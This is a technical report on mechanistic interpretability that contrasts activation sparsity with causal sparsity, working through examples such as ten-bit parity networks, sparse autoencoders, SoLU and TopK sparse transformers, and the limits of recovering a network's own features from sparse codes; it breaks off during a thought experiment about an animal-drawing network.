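# Activation Sparsity and Causal Sparsity as Definitions of an Interpretable Neural Network

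## Units, interventions and causal graphs

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers. Training changes those numbers gradually until the function does its task well, and nobody needs to know how it works. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to find out. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal.

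Many researchers expect sparse networks to be easier to understand, but they use "sparse" for two different properties, neither of which implies the other. A network has activation sparsity if few of its internal units are active on any one input. A network has causal sparsity if few of the possible direct causal relations between its units exist.

### Neurons, features and superposition

The basic unit of a network is the neuron. It multiplies each of its inputs by a number, the weight of that connection, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(0, z), which keeps positive sums unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. The result is the neuron's activation, and a ReLU neuron is active when its activation is above zero. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes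 the previous layer's activations as its inputs. If a is the list of activations in one layer and a′ the list in the next, then a′ = σ(Wa + b), where W is the table of weights, b the list of biases and σ the nonlinear function. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with every input.

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, also have a residual stream, a list of numbers that the model carries along for each token (a word or a piece of one). Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel. Every layer takes its input from the stream through a linear map and adds its output back through another, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the token's original encoding and everything earlier layers have added. They estimate that halfway through a 50-layer model, the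 neurons in earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by about 100 to one, as do the neurons in later layers.

Interpretability researchers hope to find features in these numbers. A feature is a direction in activation space, or a learned unit, that they take to represent one concept, such as "this text is in French". In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three working definitions of a feature but did not commit to any, and three years later Sharkey and colleagues still found satisfying formal definitions elusive. This is a problem for anyone who wants to define interpretability by counting features.

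Some neurons stand for a single feature, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. The essay *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* mentions neurons in vision models that fire for both poetry and dice. The best-known explanation is the superposition hypothesis, that a network stores more features than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions.

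Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work out the smallest case, in which two features are stored in a single number. Each feature is 1 with a small probability p and 0 otherwise, independently of the other, and the network stores only the difference h = f₁ − f₂. A later layer can then recover the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). This fails only when both features are present, because they cancel and h is 0, the same value as when neither is present. That happens with probability p², or once in 10,000 inputs if p is one percent. Errors are therefore rare when the features are rare, but the recovery depends on the nonlinearity, because the best linear readout explains only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are.

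Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, though, merely because the features lie at an angle to them. Shi and colleagues take two features on perpendicular directions and rotate both by 45 degrees. Each neuron then responds to both features, but the directions are still perpendicular and no information is lost.

This report uses "unit" to mean any internal variable that an experimenter can read and change, because it is unclear whether neurons or features are the right parts to study. A unit can be a neuron or a feature that a separate tool has extracted. The most popular such tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary.

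### A network as a causal model

A causal model consists of variables and, for each variable, a rule that sets its value given the values of others. Its graph has an arrow from Y to X if Y is a direct cause, or "parent", of X. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines Y as a parent of X if and only if, with all the other variables held at some setting, switching Y from one value to another can change the value of X.

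A trained network fits this description exactly. The variables are its activations, the rules are the formulas that compute them, and the input comes from outside. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls this reading standard in the field. The model is also deterministic, as *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) points out, so an input and an intervention together determine every activation and the output. The simplest kind of intervention, called a "hard" intervention, replaces a variable's rule with a fixed value chosen by the experimenter. The rest of the network then computes as usual from the changed value.

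Economies and the weather are hard to measure and manipulate, but Geiger and colleagues note that one can measure and change the variables of a neural network with perfect precision. They add that, in a sense, we already know all the low-level causal facts about a network, because its weights and activation functions account for everything it does. But this account doesn't help a person understand the network, so an explanation has to be more than a true and complete list of causes.

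The graph of an ordinary network has the same problem. Nearly all its weights are nonzero, so nearly every neuron in one layer has an arrow to every neuron in the next. Bleher (2026), in *The Tangled Web They Weave*, observes that intervening on single neurons reveals a link to every downstream neuron, which merely reproduces the architecture. This is partly because one variable counts as a parent of another if changing it makes a difference at even one setting of the other variables. An arrow can meet this definition and still have no effect on a given input. It is therefore useful to distinguish the global graph, which contains the arrows that matter on at least some inputs, from the per-input graph, which contains only those that matter on one given input.

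The most common intervention is ablation, in which the experimenter replaces a unit's activation with a fixed value, reruns the network and checks whether the output changes. If the output stays the same, the unit probably wasn't needed for that input, or another unit compensated for its loss. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) warns that zero is an arbitrary replacement value, because a unit's neutral activation may not be zero. The usual alternatives are the unit's mean activation over many inputs and its activation on another input (called resampling).

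The choice of replacement value can decide the result of an ablation. Researchers often test a proposed circuit, a subgraph that supposedly carries out some behaviour, by keeping it and ablating everything else. In one such test, *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) found that the model's prediction survived in 33 percent of cases with zeros and in 3 percent with resampled values. The higher figure makes the circuit look better than it is, because most of what the model adds to the stream at a given position pushes against the token it ends up predicting, and zeroing the rest of the model removes that opposition. Bleher instead lowers a unit's activation by changing the input, out of concern that zeroing can put the network into a state that no input would produce. Every arrow found by ablation therefore depends to some degree on the replacement value.

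### Activation, circuit and weight sparsity

Leo Gao, who co-wrote *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), distinguishes three kinds of sparsity. Activation sparsity means that each feature activates only occasionally. Circuit sparsity means that most features have no connection to most other features, which is causal sparsity with features as the variables. Weight sparsity means that most of the network's weights are zero.

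Weight sparsity is a property of the parameters and can be checked by counting the nonzero weights. As Gao states, it leads to circuit sparsity only if the neurons and residual stream channels themselves serve as the features. If the features are instead directions spread over many neurons, a few nonzero weights can still link many features.

*Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes an alternative to weight sparsity that leaves the original network's weights unchanged and looks for features with few strong connections between them. Gao values zero weights because a zero weight guarantees that there is no interaction, not even a small connection that exists only because features overlap. However, weight-sparse models take a great deal of compute to train.

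### The parity of ten bits, computed in two ways

The parity function shows how much activation sparsity and causal sparsity can differ. The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. For two bits, this is the exclusive or (XOR). The textbook *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) gives two ways to construct the parity function, and both scale to ten bits.

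The first network is a lookup table. Ten bits can form 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns, and the network has one hidden ReLU neuron, a detector, for each. A detector gives weight +1 to the bits that are 1 in its pattern and −1 to the bits that are 0, and its bias is 1 minus the number of ones in the pattern. The sum is 1 on the detector's own pattern, and each bit that differs from the pattern lowers it by 1, so the detector returns 0 on any other pattern. The output neuron adds up the 512 detectors whose patterns have an odd number of ones.

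On every input, exactly one of the 1,024 detectors is active, which is about as sparse as activations can get. But the wiring is not sparse. Each detector must take all ten bits as input, which makes 10,240 incoming arrows, and 512 more lead to the output. Using broader patterns would not remove any of these arrows. Flipping any one bit changes the answer, so a pattern that left a bit open would match both odd and even strings.

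The second design is a chain. One XOR gate combines the first two bits, the next combines that result with the third bit, and so on until the ninth gate outputs the answer. The textbook arranges its gates as a tree, which needs the same number. Each of the nine gates has two inputs, so the graph has 18 arrows. On a random input, each gate is active with probability one half. On average 4.5 of the nine are active, so activation is not sparse.

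The comparison still holds when the gates are built from ReLU neurons. Each XOR gate takes three neurons. Two hidden neurons compute ReLU(x + y) and ReLU(x + y − 1), and a third subtracts twice the second's output from the first's. The chain then has 27 neurons and 54 arrows, and on a random input half of the neurons are active on average, as before.

Causal sparsity means that few of the possible causal relations are present, so the measure depends on which arrows count as possible. If arrows can run only from one layer to the next, the lookup table has 10,752 of 11,264 possible arrows, or 95 percent. If the detectors could also have affected one another, the number of possible arrows rises above half a million and the table's share drops to 2 percent, below the chain's 14 percent (18 of 126) counted the same way. The number of arrows into each unit is harder to manipulate. It is ten for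 each detector and 512 for the table's output, compared with two for each gate.

The two designs also respond differently to ablation. Setting one detector in the table to zero produces a wrong answer on at most one of the 1,024 inputs, whereas setting any gate in the chain to zero produces a wrong answer on the half of the inputs for which that gate should be active.

Networks can also compute parity in other ways, so the function does not determine the mechanism. *Spectral Higher-Order Neural Networks Have Sharp Expressivity Bounds* (2026) proves that one hidden layer of ten ReLU neurons is enough for ten bits. A construction in *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (2026) uses eight layers of at most two neurons each.

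*A Tale of Two Circuits* (Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla, 2023) offers some evidence about which design training produces. Its networks had one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons and were trained on the parity of three bits hidden among forty. In five runs, the neurons that ended up controlling the output numbered 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8. A full lookup table for three bits has 8 detectors and a trimmed version has 6, so Merrill and colleagues suspect that the networks learned something like a table, although a design with only 4 neurons exists. The evidence is thin because it rests on the number of neurons, and a network with a single hidden layer could not have learned a chain of gates. Still, it suggests that training can produce a lookup table.

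Most readers would surely say that the chain is the design that explains parity, because it contains a simple rule, which is to keep a running answer and flip it at every 1. Someone who understands the rule can extend the chain to an eleventh bit by adding one gate, whereas the table would have to double in size. Every detector in the table has a clear meaning, and for any input one can point to the single detector that fired, but a person could learn all 1,024 meanings without noticing that the network counts ones modulo two.

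The parity example doesn't show that causal sparsity makes a network interpretable, because parity has a short rule and the chain happens to follow it. If the 1,024 answers were instead chosen by coin tosses, the smallest circuit of two-input gates that computes them would almost certainly need dozens of gates, and there would be no reason to expect any of them to mean anything on its own. The circuit's graph might still have far fewer arrows than the table, but a reader who wanted to know what the network does could well prefer the table.

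## Activation sparsity: few units active at a time

Let aᵢ(x) be the activation of unit i on input x. The unit is active on that input if |aᵢ(x)| exceeds a threshold τ, which is zero or slightly above it. A network of n units has activation sparsity if, on nearly every input, only a small fraction of the n units are active. In a language model, an input usually means one token in its context, because the model computes a new set of activations for every token.

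The definition does not specify how small the fraction must be. Zylberberg and DeWeese (2013), in *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes*, complain that neuroscientists use "sparse" both to compare two networks and to describe a single one, although the boundary between sparse and dense activity is open to interpretation. Saying that one network is sparser than another is usually safer than calling a single network sparse.

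### Sparsity per input and sparsity per unit

We can count how many units are active on a given input, or how many inputs activate a given unit. Both counts were one in the lookup table for parity, but they can differ. The table below shows three ways four units, A to D, could respond to four inputs.

| | One unit each | One busy unit | One busy input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active on input 1 | A | A | A, B, C, D |
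| Active on input 2 | B | A | none |
| Active on input 3 | C | A | none |
| Active on input 4 | D | A | none |
| Active units per input | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4, 0, 0, 0 |
| Active inputs per unit | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |

In all three cases the average input activates a quarter of the units, and the average unit is active on a quarter of the inputs. If T of the N × n pairs of input and unit are active, both averages equal T/(Nn), because both count the same pairs. However, they don't show how the activity is distributed. If A is active on every input and B, C and D are never active, each input activates only one unit, but knowing that A is on does not tell the inputs apart. Each unit is active on only one input if input 1 activates all four units and the other inputs activate none, but an account of input 1 then has to mention every unit.

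Neuroscientists call the two properties population sparseness and lifetime sparseness. According to *Contrast normalization contributes to a biologically-plausible model of receptive-field development*, they correlate surprisingly poorly for some coding schemes. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) warn that researchers working on sparse autoencoders sometimes conflate them. Papers usually report how many units are active per input, but the number of inputs that activate each unit is more relevant to whether a unit responds to only one thing.

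Something like the busy-unit case occurs in practice. In the sparse autoencoders Zhang and Wang evaluated, which had 4,000 to 128,000 features each, the ten features that fired most often supplied a median of 7.8 percent of the total activation on an input. They also cite a dictionary of 34 million features in which all but about 12 million were "dead," meaning they hardly ever fired.

### Four measures and where they disagree

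Researchers have several ways to put a number on the sparsity of a list of activations a₁, …, aₙ. Four common ones are:

- The L0 count, Σᵢ 1[|aᵢ| > τ], which is the number of active units.
- The L1 norm, Σᵢ |aᵢ|, which is the total amount of activation.
- The kurtosis, (1/n) Σᵢ ((aᵢ − μ)/σ)⁴ − 3, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the activations. It is high when a few values lie far from the mean, and subtracting 3 gives a normal distribution a score of zero.
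- The effective count at 95 percent, which is the smallest k for which the k largest values of |aᵢ| add up to at least 95 percent of the L1 norm.

The next table applies them, with τ = 0, to three invented patterns over ten units.

| Activations | L0 count | L1 norm | Kurtosis | Effective count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two units at 4.5, eight at 0 | 2 | 9 | 0.25 | 2 |
| One unit at 8.64, nine at 0.04 | 10 | 9 | 5.11 | 1 |
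| Nine units at 1, one at 0 | 9 | 9 | 5.11 | 9 |

The L1 norm does not distinguish the patterns. It also halves if every activation halves, even though the number of active units stays the same. It is useful in training because, unlike the L0 count, it falls gradually as an activation shrinks, so adjusting the weights gradually can reduce it.

The pattern with one strong unit is the densest by L0 count because its nine faint activations are counted too. Raising τ from 0 to 0.05 would reduce its count from ten to one. Zhang and Wang set τ at 0.00001 and also report effective counts, since a network can have many activations that are negligible but not zero. However, the effective count is based on each unit's share of the activation, not its share of the effect on the output, and a faint unit with large outgoing weights may affect the output a great deal.

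Kurtosis gives the same score to one active unit among nine nearly silent ones as to one silent unit among nine active ones, because in both cases one value is far from the rest. This matters little for codes whose values scatter evenly around zero, but more for ReLU neurons, whose activations are never negative. *Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (2008) checked the common measures against six criteria and found that only the Gini index, better known as a measure of income inequality, satisfied them all. Interpretability researchers still mostly report L0, the number of active units, probably because it is easy to picture.

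### From the visual cortex to language models

The idea of looking for a sparse code came into machine learning largely from neuroscience. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, wanted to explain why simple cells in the primary visual cortex respond to short edges at particular places, angles and scales. They described a small patch of an image, I, as a sum of basis functions φᵢ, each multiplied by a coefficient aᵢ that changes from patch to patch. Their algorithm then searched for the functions and coefficients that minimize

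‖I − Σᵢ aᵢφᵢ‖² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ/σ),

where σ is a scaling constant. The first term is the error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty on activity spread over many coefficients, and λ sets its weight. Olshausen and Field tried three penalties, S(x) = |x|, log(1 + x²) and −exp(−x²), with similar results.

They trained 192 basis functions on patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten photographs of natural scenes. Most of the functions became small oriented edges like those that simple cells respond to. The kurtosis of the coefficients was 20, compared with 7.0 for random functions under the same penalty, and the reconstruction error was 10 percent of the images' variance. When they composed artificial images from a few known parts, the algorithm recovered the parts, even when these overlapped. *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997) covers the case that matters most for superposition,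 in which the code has more basis functions than the input has dimensions.

Olshausen and Field wanted to make the coefficients as statistically independent as possible, not to make them readable. But Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, suspect that much of sparse coding's popularity comes from how easy its results are to interpret. From 2022 on, interpretability researchers applied sparse coding to language models, replacing the image patch with a vector of the model's activations.

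### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder minimizes the same kind of loss function as Olshausen and Field's algorithm, but it computes the coefficients in a single step instead of solving a new optimization problem for each input. The autoencoder has three parts.

The encoder takes an activation vector h with d numbers and computes m feature activations, where m is much larger than d:

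f = ReLU(W(h − b) + c).

Here W is a table of weights, and b and c are lists of biases. The dictionary contains one direction vᵢ for each feature, and the sparse autoencoder rebuilds the activation vector as a weighted sum of these directions:

ĥ = b + Σᵢ fᵢvᵢ.

The loss, which training minimizes over many activation vectors, is

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ.

The last sum is the L1 norm, since no fᵢ is negative. The directions must keep a fixed length during training. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty by shrinking all the feature activations and lengthening all the directions, without making the activations sparser.

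A toy example with two dimensions and three features illustrates a full pass. Let the directions be v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (0, 1) and v₃ = (0.6, 0.8), with b = 0 and λ = 1. Let W have rows (1, −1), (−1.5, 1) and (1, 1), and let c = (0, 0, −2.5). The activation vector is h = (3, 4).

1. The encoder's three sums are 3 − 4 = −1, −4.5 + 4 = −0.5 and 3 + 4 − 2.5 = 4.5.
2. The ReLU sets the negative sums to zero, so f = (0, 0, 4.5) and one feature is active.
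3. The reconstruction is 4.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.7, 3.6).
4. The squared error is 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.25 and the penalty is 4.5, so the loss is 4.75.

Setting the first two features to 3 and 4 reproduces h exactly, with a penalty of 7. Setting only the third feature to 5 also reproduces h exactly, with a penalty of 5. The code with one feature therefore has the lower penalty, as intended. But the penalty also has an unwanted effect: it lowers the best value for the third feature from the correct 5 to 4.5. It systematically pulls activations below the values that would give the best reconstruction.

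The TopK variant avoids this by dropping the penalty. It keeps the K largest of the encoder's sums and sets the rest to zero. With K = 1, training can move the third bias to −2. The sums are then −1, −0.5 and 5, so only the 5 is kept, and the reconstruction is exactly (3, 4). However, K is the same for every input, however simple or complicated. Another variant, BatchTopK, relaxes this by applying the limit to a whole batch of inputs. TopK also controls only the number of active features per input. It does not prevent a few features from taking most of the K places while others stop activating, so developers add separate remedies for these dead features.

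### Networks built to be activation-sparse

A sparse autoencoder leaves the original network's activations dense. The alternative is to build the network itself so that few neurons are active at a time, and then interpret the neurons directly.

Elhage and colleagues tried this in 2022 with the softmax linear unit, or SoLU. In a transformer's MLP layers (the layers made of ordinary neurons), they replaced the usual nonlinear function with

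SoLU(z) = z · softmax(z),

where softmax turns the list z into positive fractions that add up to 1, with the largest fractions going to the largest entries. One strong neuron passes almost unchanged, so (4, 0, 0, 0) stays at about (4, 0, 0, 0). Activity spread evenly over four neurons shrinks, so (1, 1, 1, 1) becomes (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). The fractions are never exactly zero, which means that SoLU lowers the effective count but not the L0 count at a threshold of zero.

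To see whether this made neurons easier to interpret, some of the researchers, without knowing which model a neuron came from, looked at text snippets on which it fired strongly. They spent one or two minutes on each of 600 neurons and called a neuron interpretable if a single rule seemed to explain at least 80 percent of its strongest firings. The share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35 to about 60 percent in models with 1 to 40 layers, but only from 33 to 42 percent in the largest model, which had 64 layers.

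SoLU alone reduced performance as much as making the model 30 to 50 percent smaller. Elhage and colleagues recovered the loss by adding a LayerNorm, an operation that rescales a vector to a standard size. But rescaling also undoes much of SoLU's effect. If a feature is spread over many neurons, SoLU shrinks it and the LayerNorm enlarges it again for the next layer. Someone who inspects the activations between these two steps sees only the few strong neurons. Elhage and colleagues concluded that SoLU probably makes some features easier to find and hides others. They later became more pessimistic about the test, because a neuron may have one clear meaning when it fires most strongly but not when it fires more weakly.

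A newer design leaves no faint activations in which features could hide. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, put the TopK rule inside the model. Each MLP layer computes

V_out · TopK(ReLU(V_in z)),

where z is the layer's input from the residual stream. Their main model has five layers and a residual stream of 256 numbers, and they trained it on short children's stories written by GPT-4. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, of which at most eight are active on any token. By the counting identity, the average neuron fires on at most about one token in a thousand. The sparsity is only in the activations of the MLP layers. The weights are dense, as are the residual stream and the attention layers, which move information between tokens.

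Korznikov and colleagues scored 100 random neurons with an automated test. A language model reads the contexts in which a neuron fires most strongly and writes a description. Using only that description, it then predicts which of 20 new examples make the neuron fire. Half of them do, so guessing would score 0.5. The sparse model's neurons scored 0.866, compared with 0.605 for a dense model with the same loss and 0.667 for a dense model with the same number of neurons. The last comparison shows that the gain comes from sparsity and not merely from having more neurons.

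They also looked for circuits. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model kept 95 percent of the probability it gives to "eat" when all but 11 MLP neurons were set to zero. Of 15 further prompts, 14 needed at most 50 neurons to reach that level, with a median of 12. Zero is a less arbitrary replacement value here than in an ordinary network, because a typical neuron in this model is at zero nearly all the time. But the prompts were easy ones, for which the full model gave the next token a probability of at least 80 percent.

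The cost in loss is modest but real. The dense model that matches the sparse one has 1,024 neurons per layer, so sparsity required eight times as many. Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models of different widths and sparsities and fitted the formula

loss ≈ 1.696 · M^(−0.038) · K^(−0.015),

where M is the number of neurons per layer divided by 256. Going from 64 active neurons to eight raises the predicted loss by about 3 percent, which a layer about 2.3 times as wide would make up for. Extra width has its own problems. At twice the main model's width, 22.9 percent of the neurons were dead, compared with 3.5 percent in the main model. And a model with five layers and a diet of children's stories says little about how the formula would hold up for a large one.

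Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) studied larger models in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*. Before every MLP layer, they placed a bottleneck that lets through only a few features from a large fixed dictionary. At 1.3 billion parameters, their model needed 20 billion tokens of training text to reach about the same loss as a dense model trained on 3 billion tokens. They estimated that training took 8 to 14 times as much compute in total as training a dense model. This is a large increase for a commercial developer, but far below the 100 to 1,000 times that they cite for weight-sparse transformers.

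Korznikov and colleagues also used the Sparse Transformer to study superposition, since its inner workings are known. They trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of its sparse layers, which has 8,192. Each dense neuron mixed roughly 150 of the sparse ones, often with unrelated meanings. Compression alone was therefore enough to turn readable neurons into polysemantic ones, as the superposition hypothesis predicts.

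### The argument from superposition

The hypothesis also supplies the main theoretical reason to expect that sparse activations will be readable. Researchers seldom write the argument out in full, but it needs something like these premises:

1. The data have many more properties worth representing than a layer of the network has neurons.
2. Any one input has only a few of these properties.
3. The network represents each property as a direction, and its activation vector is approximately the sum of the directions of the properties present, each multiplied by its strength.
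4. Since there are more properties than dimensions, the directions overlap and single neurons respond to unrelated properties. The network still works because few properties are present at once.
5. If a large set of units can reproduce the activations with only a few units active at a time, those units correspond to the network's own directions.
6. A person can find out what such a unit stands for by looking at the inputs that activate it.
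7. A person can take in a short list of units whose meanings are known.

When only a few units are active at a time, the network's state on any input can be described by a short list of things that a person understands.

Some arithmetic shows why premise 4 depends on premise 2. Let the directions wᵢ have length 1 and let the activation vector be h = Σᵢ fᵢwᵢ. Reading the vector along direction j gives

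wⱼ · h = fⱼ + Σ fᵢ(wᵢ · wⱼ),

where the sum runs over all the other features that are present. Mack and colleagues construct dictionaries in which no two directions overlap by more than 2/√d + 1/d, which is about 0.045 in a space of 2,048 dimensions. If ten features of strength 1 are present, the other nine can distort the reading by at most 0.4, and usually by much less because positive and negative overlaps partly cancel. If a thousand are present, the worst case is about 45, which would bury the feature's own value of 1.

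The SoLU results are some evidence for premise 4. Performance fell when the design discouraged spreading features over neurons and recovered when the LayerNorm allowed this spreading again. Elhage and colleagues call this circumstantial evidence for superposition, which seems fair because a LayerNorm can improve training for other reasons.

The argument depends mostly on premise 5. Part of the premise's appeal comes from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. As Shi and colleagues explain, a single linear map that can read back any combination of active features needs close to the square of the number of active features in dimensions. A method that searches for the sparsest explanation needs a number of dimensions only roughly proportional to the number of active features. But that method starts from known directions, whereas a sparse autoencoder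 also has to learn them. Korznikov and colleagues tested a sparse autoencoder and a transcoder, which learns to predict a layer's output from its input, on the Sparse Transformer, where the true directions are known. They gave both tools the right number of features and the right K. The closest matches in the sparse autoencoder's dictionary had an average cosine similarity of only 0.465 with the true directions, where 1 means identical. The transcoder reached 0.709.

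When a network has built-in sparsity, the sparse units are part of the network itself, so the argument doesn't need premise 5. It depends more on premise 6, because a neuron that rarely fires could still fire for two unrelated reasons.

In Premise 7, sparsity limits how much a reader has to hold in mind. Zhang and Wang point out that a dictionary could have exactly one feature for every concept and still activate thousands of features on a single input, and nobody could use an explanation with a thousand terms. This is separate from the argument's use of sparsity as a clue for finding the right units, and a code could succeed at either and fail at the other.

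## What sparse activations show about a network, and what they leave open

In the argument from superposition, only the premise about recovering a network's own directions from a sparse code is supported by a theorem, and that theorem proves only part of the premise.

### When the sparsest code is unique

Suppose we already know the dictionary and its directions all have length 1. Its coherence m is the largest overlap |vᵢ · vⱼ| between any two different directions. If a vector is an exact combination of fewer than (1 + 1/m)/2 directions, no other combination of that many directions or fewer produces it. At m = 0.1 the bound is 5.5, so a code with at most five active features is the unique sparsest code for its vector.

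If two such codes produced the same vector, subtracting one from the other would leave a combination of fewer than 1 + 1/m directions that adds up to zero. Let c be the size of the largest coefficient in this combination. The other directions would have to cancel the direction with that coefficient. Each contributes at most mc along it, and there are fewer than 1/m of them, so together they contribute less than c. The combination therefore can't add up to zero, so the two codes can't produce the same vector.

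Codes with more active features than the bound allows may not be unique. Shi and colleagues give the example of three directions in a plane, each 120 degrees from the others. The coherence is 0.5, so the theorem covers only codes with one active feature. Because the directions add up to zero, an input with all three features at equal strength produces the same activations as an input with none.

The bound is also low for networks of realistic size. The dictionaries that Mack and colleagues constructed have a coherence of about 0.045 in 2,048 dimensions, which guarantees uniqueness for at most eleven active features. The best possible large dictionary in that space would raise the limit only to about 23. Sparse autoencoders for language models often have between 40 and 200 active features per token. Stronger conditions on the dictionary can guarantee uniqueness for longer codes, but someone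 would have to show that the network's own directions meet them.

The more serious problem is that a sparse autoencoder also has to learn the dictionary, and the wrong dictionary can give a sparser code than the right one. In the extreme case, a dictionary with a separate direction for every vector in the data reconstructs each one perfectly with a single active feature, but identifies none of the underlying features.

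Makelov and coauthors (2025), whose work Shi and colleagues review, found a less extreme case. They drew points in 100 dimensions from two round clouds, giving exactly two true features. A dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed features had a lower loss than the best two-feature dictionary at every sparsity penalty weight up to about 7. More data would not change this result, because the comparison already assumes infinite data.

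Some theorems guarantee that a learned dictionary is the right one, but they assume that a particular process generates the activations. Experiments on synthetic data, where the true directions are known, have had mixed results. In a 2026 test of sparse autoencoders, Korznikov and coauthors drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and trained dictionaries of the same size at the matching sparsity. According to Shi and colleagues, BatchTopK autoencoders explained about 67 percent of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a close match in the dictionary (a cosine similarity above 0.8). Plain TopK autoencoders recovered 99.9 percent of the directions in the same setting. A sparse autoencoder can therefore recover the true directions, but good reconstruction is weak evidence that it has.

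### Concepts that are not rare directions

The assumption that concepts are directions has some apparent counterexamples. Engels and coauthors (2025) found that language models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles, which take up two dimensions each. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, replacing only the circular part of a layer's activations had most of the effect of replacing the whole layer. A sparse dictionary can cover a circle with many features that each respond to a short stretch of it, but a reader could describe each feature correctly without noticing the circle.

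It is unclear how much the circle of months undermines the view that features are directions. Shi and colleagues point to a competing explanation, that squeezing twelve correlated one-dimensional features into a space with fewer dimensions can produce a similar circle. If this explanation is right, each month does have its own direction, and the circle results from compression.

In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) define a concept as a set of inputs, which avoids the question of directions. They ask when features of a ReLU autoencoder can pick out exactly that set. A single feature is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can do this only if a flat boundary separates the concept from all other inputs. Several features that must all be active together can pick out more concepts, but the region where they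 are all active is always convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points.

Temperatures from 1 to 9 are a simple example. One feature can represent "hot", if that means 7 or more. "Mild", meaning 4 to 6, needs two features, one active above 3.5 and another active below 6.5. No number of jointly active features can represent "extreme", meaning 1 to 3 or 7 to 9, because a feature that is active at both ends is also active in the middle. The autoencoder could use a separate feature for each end, but then neither feature would represent "extreme". Zhang and colleagues conclude that splitting features can reduce polysemanticity but is not a universal solution. Their theorems concern what an autoencoder could represent, and a trained one may represent less.

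The assumption that concepts are rarely active is harder to test, because the autoencoder's loss already penalizes frequent activation. A feature that is active on most inputs adds to the penalty on most inputs, so leaving it out may lower the total loss. Any such features would then be part of the reconstruction error. Engels and coauthors fitted a curve to the error of autoencoders on Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, and the curve leveled off at 18.6 percent of the variance as the dictionaries grew. That is consistent with a dense part of the activations that no sparse dictionary captures, though the 18.6 percent is an extrapolation and could have other causes.

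The missing part strongly affects the network's performance. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* says that inserting a state-of-the-art autoencoder at one layer usually makes a language model about as bad as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. The best result Bushnaq knew of was a tenth, for an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4. The common "loss recovered" score makes this damage look small. In an example from the replies, a model has a loss of 2, destroying its activations raises the loss to 13, and inserting the autoencoder raises it to 3. The score is (13 − 3)/(13 − 2), or 91 percent, but an increase from 2 to 3 would undo a very large amount of training.

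### Features of the activations and features of the model

Even a perfect sparse code would not show whether the network computes with the features in it. An ordinary sparse autoencoder is trained on the activations of one layer and receives no information about how later layers use them. Critics therefore distinguish features of the activations, which capture patterns in the numbers, from features of the model, which are the variables its computations use. One proposed definition, based on causal sparsity, is that the features of the model are the units that give the simplest causal graph of the whole network, meaning the one with the fewest arrows.

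The two can differ because activations reflect patterns in the data. Suppose a network computes a function of two numbers, x and y, and every pair (x, y) in the data lies on a complicated curve. The network might make no use of the curve, but the curve would still appear in the activations, and an autoencoder could use many features to represent it.

The way a network computes can also leave misleading patterns in its activations. For example, ten ReLU neurons can jointly approximate x², with the next layer using only the one weighted sum of them that gives the answer. Nothing in the network uses the other nine independent directions in the neurons' ten-dimensional activation space. If an autoencoder is trained only on the activations, nothing in its training favors the direction that the next layer uses.

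A third kind of mismatch arises because the autoencoder's sparsity penalty favors the dictionary with fewer active features, whichever one the network uses. Suppose that a layer represents red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles, and that later layers read color and shape separately. A dictionary with features for red, blue, square and circle needs two active features per object. A dictionary with one feature for each of the four combinations needs only one, so the penalty favors it. When many things are present at once, the penalty can instead favor separate features for color and shape. With three colors and three shapes active together, a feature for every pair would mean nine active features instead of six.

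In one thought experiment, a user asks a network that draws animals to "draw me a giraffe". The first thirty layers process the request and summarize it in fifty numbers, such as furriness, size and tail length. The next thirty layers use only these numbers to work out which shapes to draw. A sparse autoencoder trained on the second half of the network, using requests for far more than fifty kinds of animal, would probably find features for "giraffe" and "elephant", and a larger dictionary might add "fat giraffe". The autoencoder would then represent the giraffe with one active feature instead of fifty numbers.

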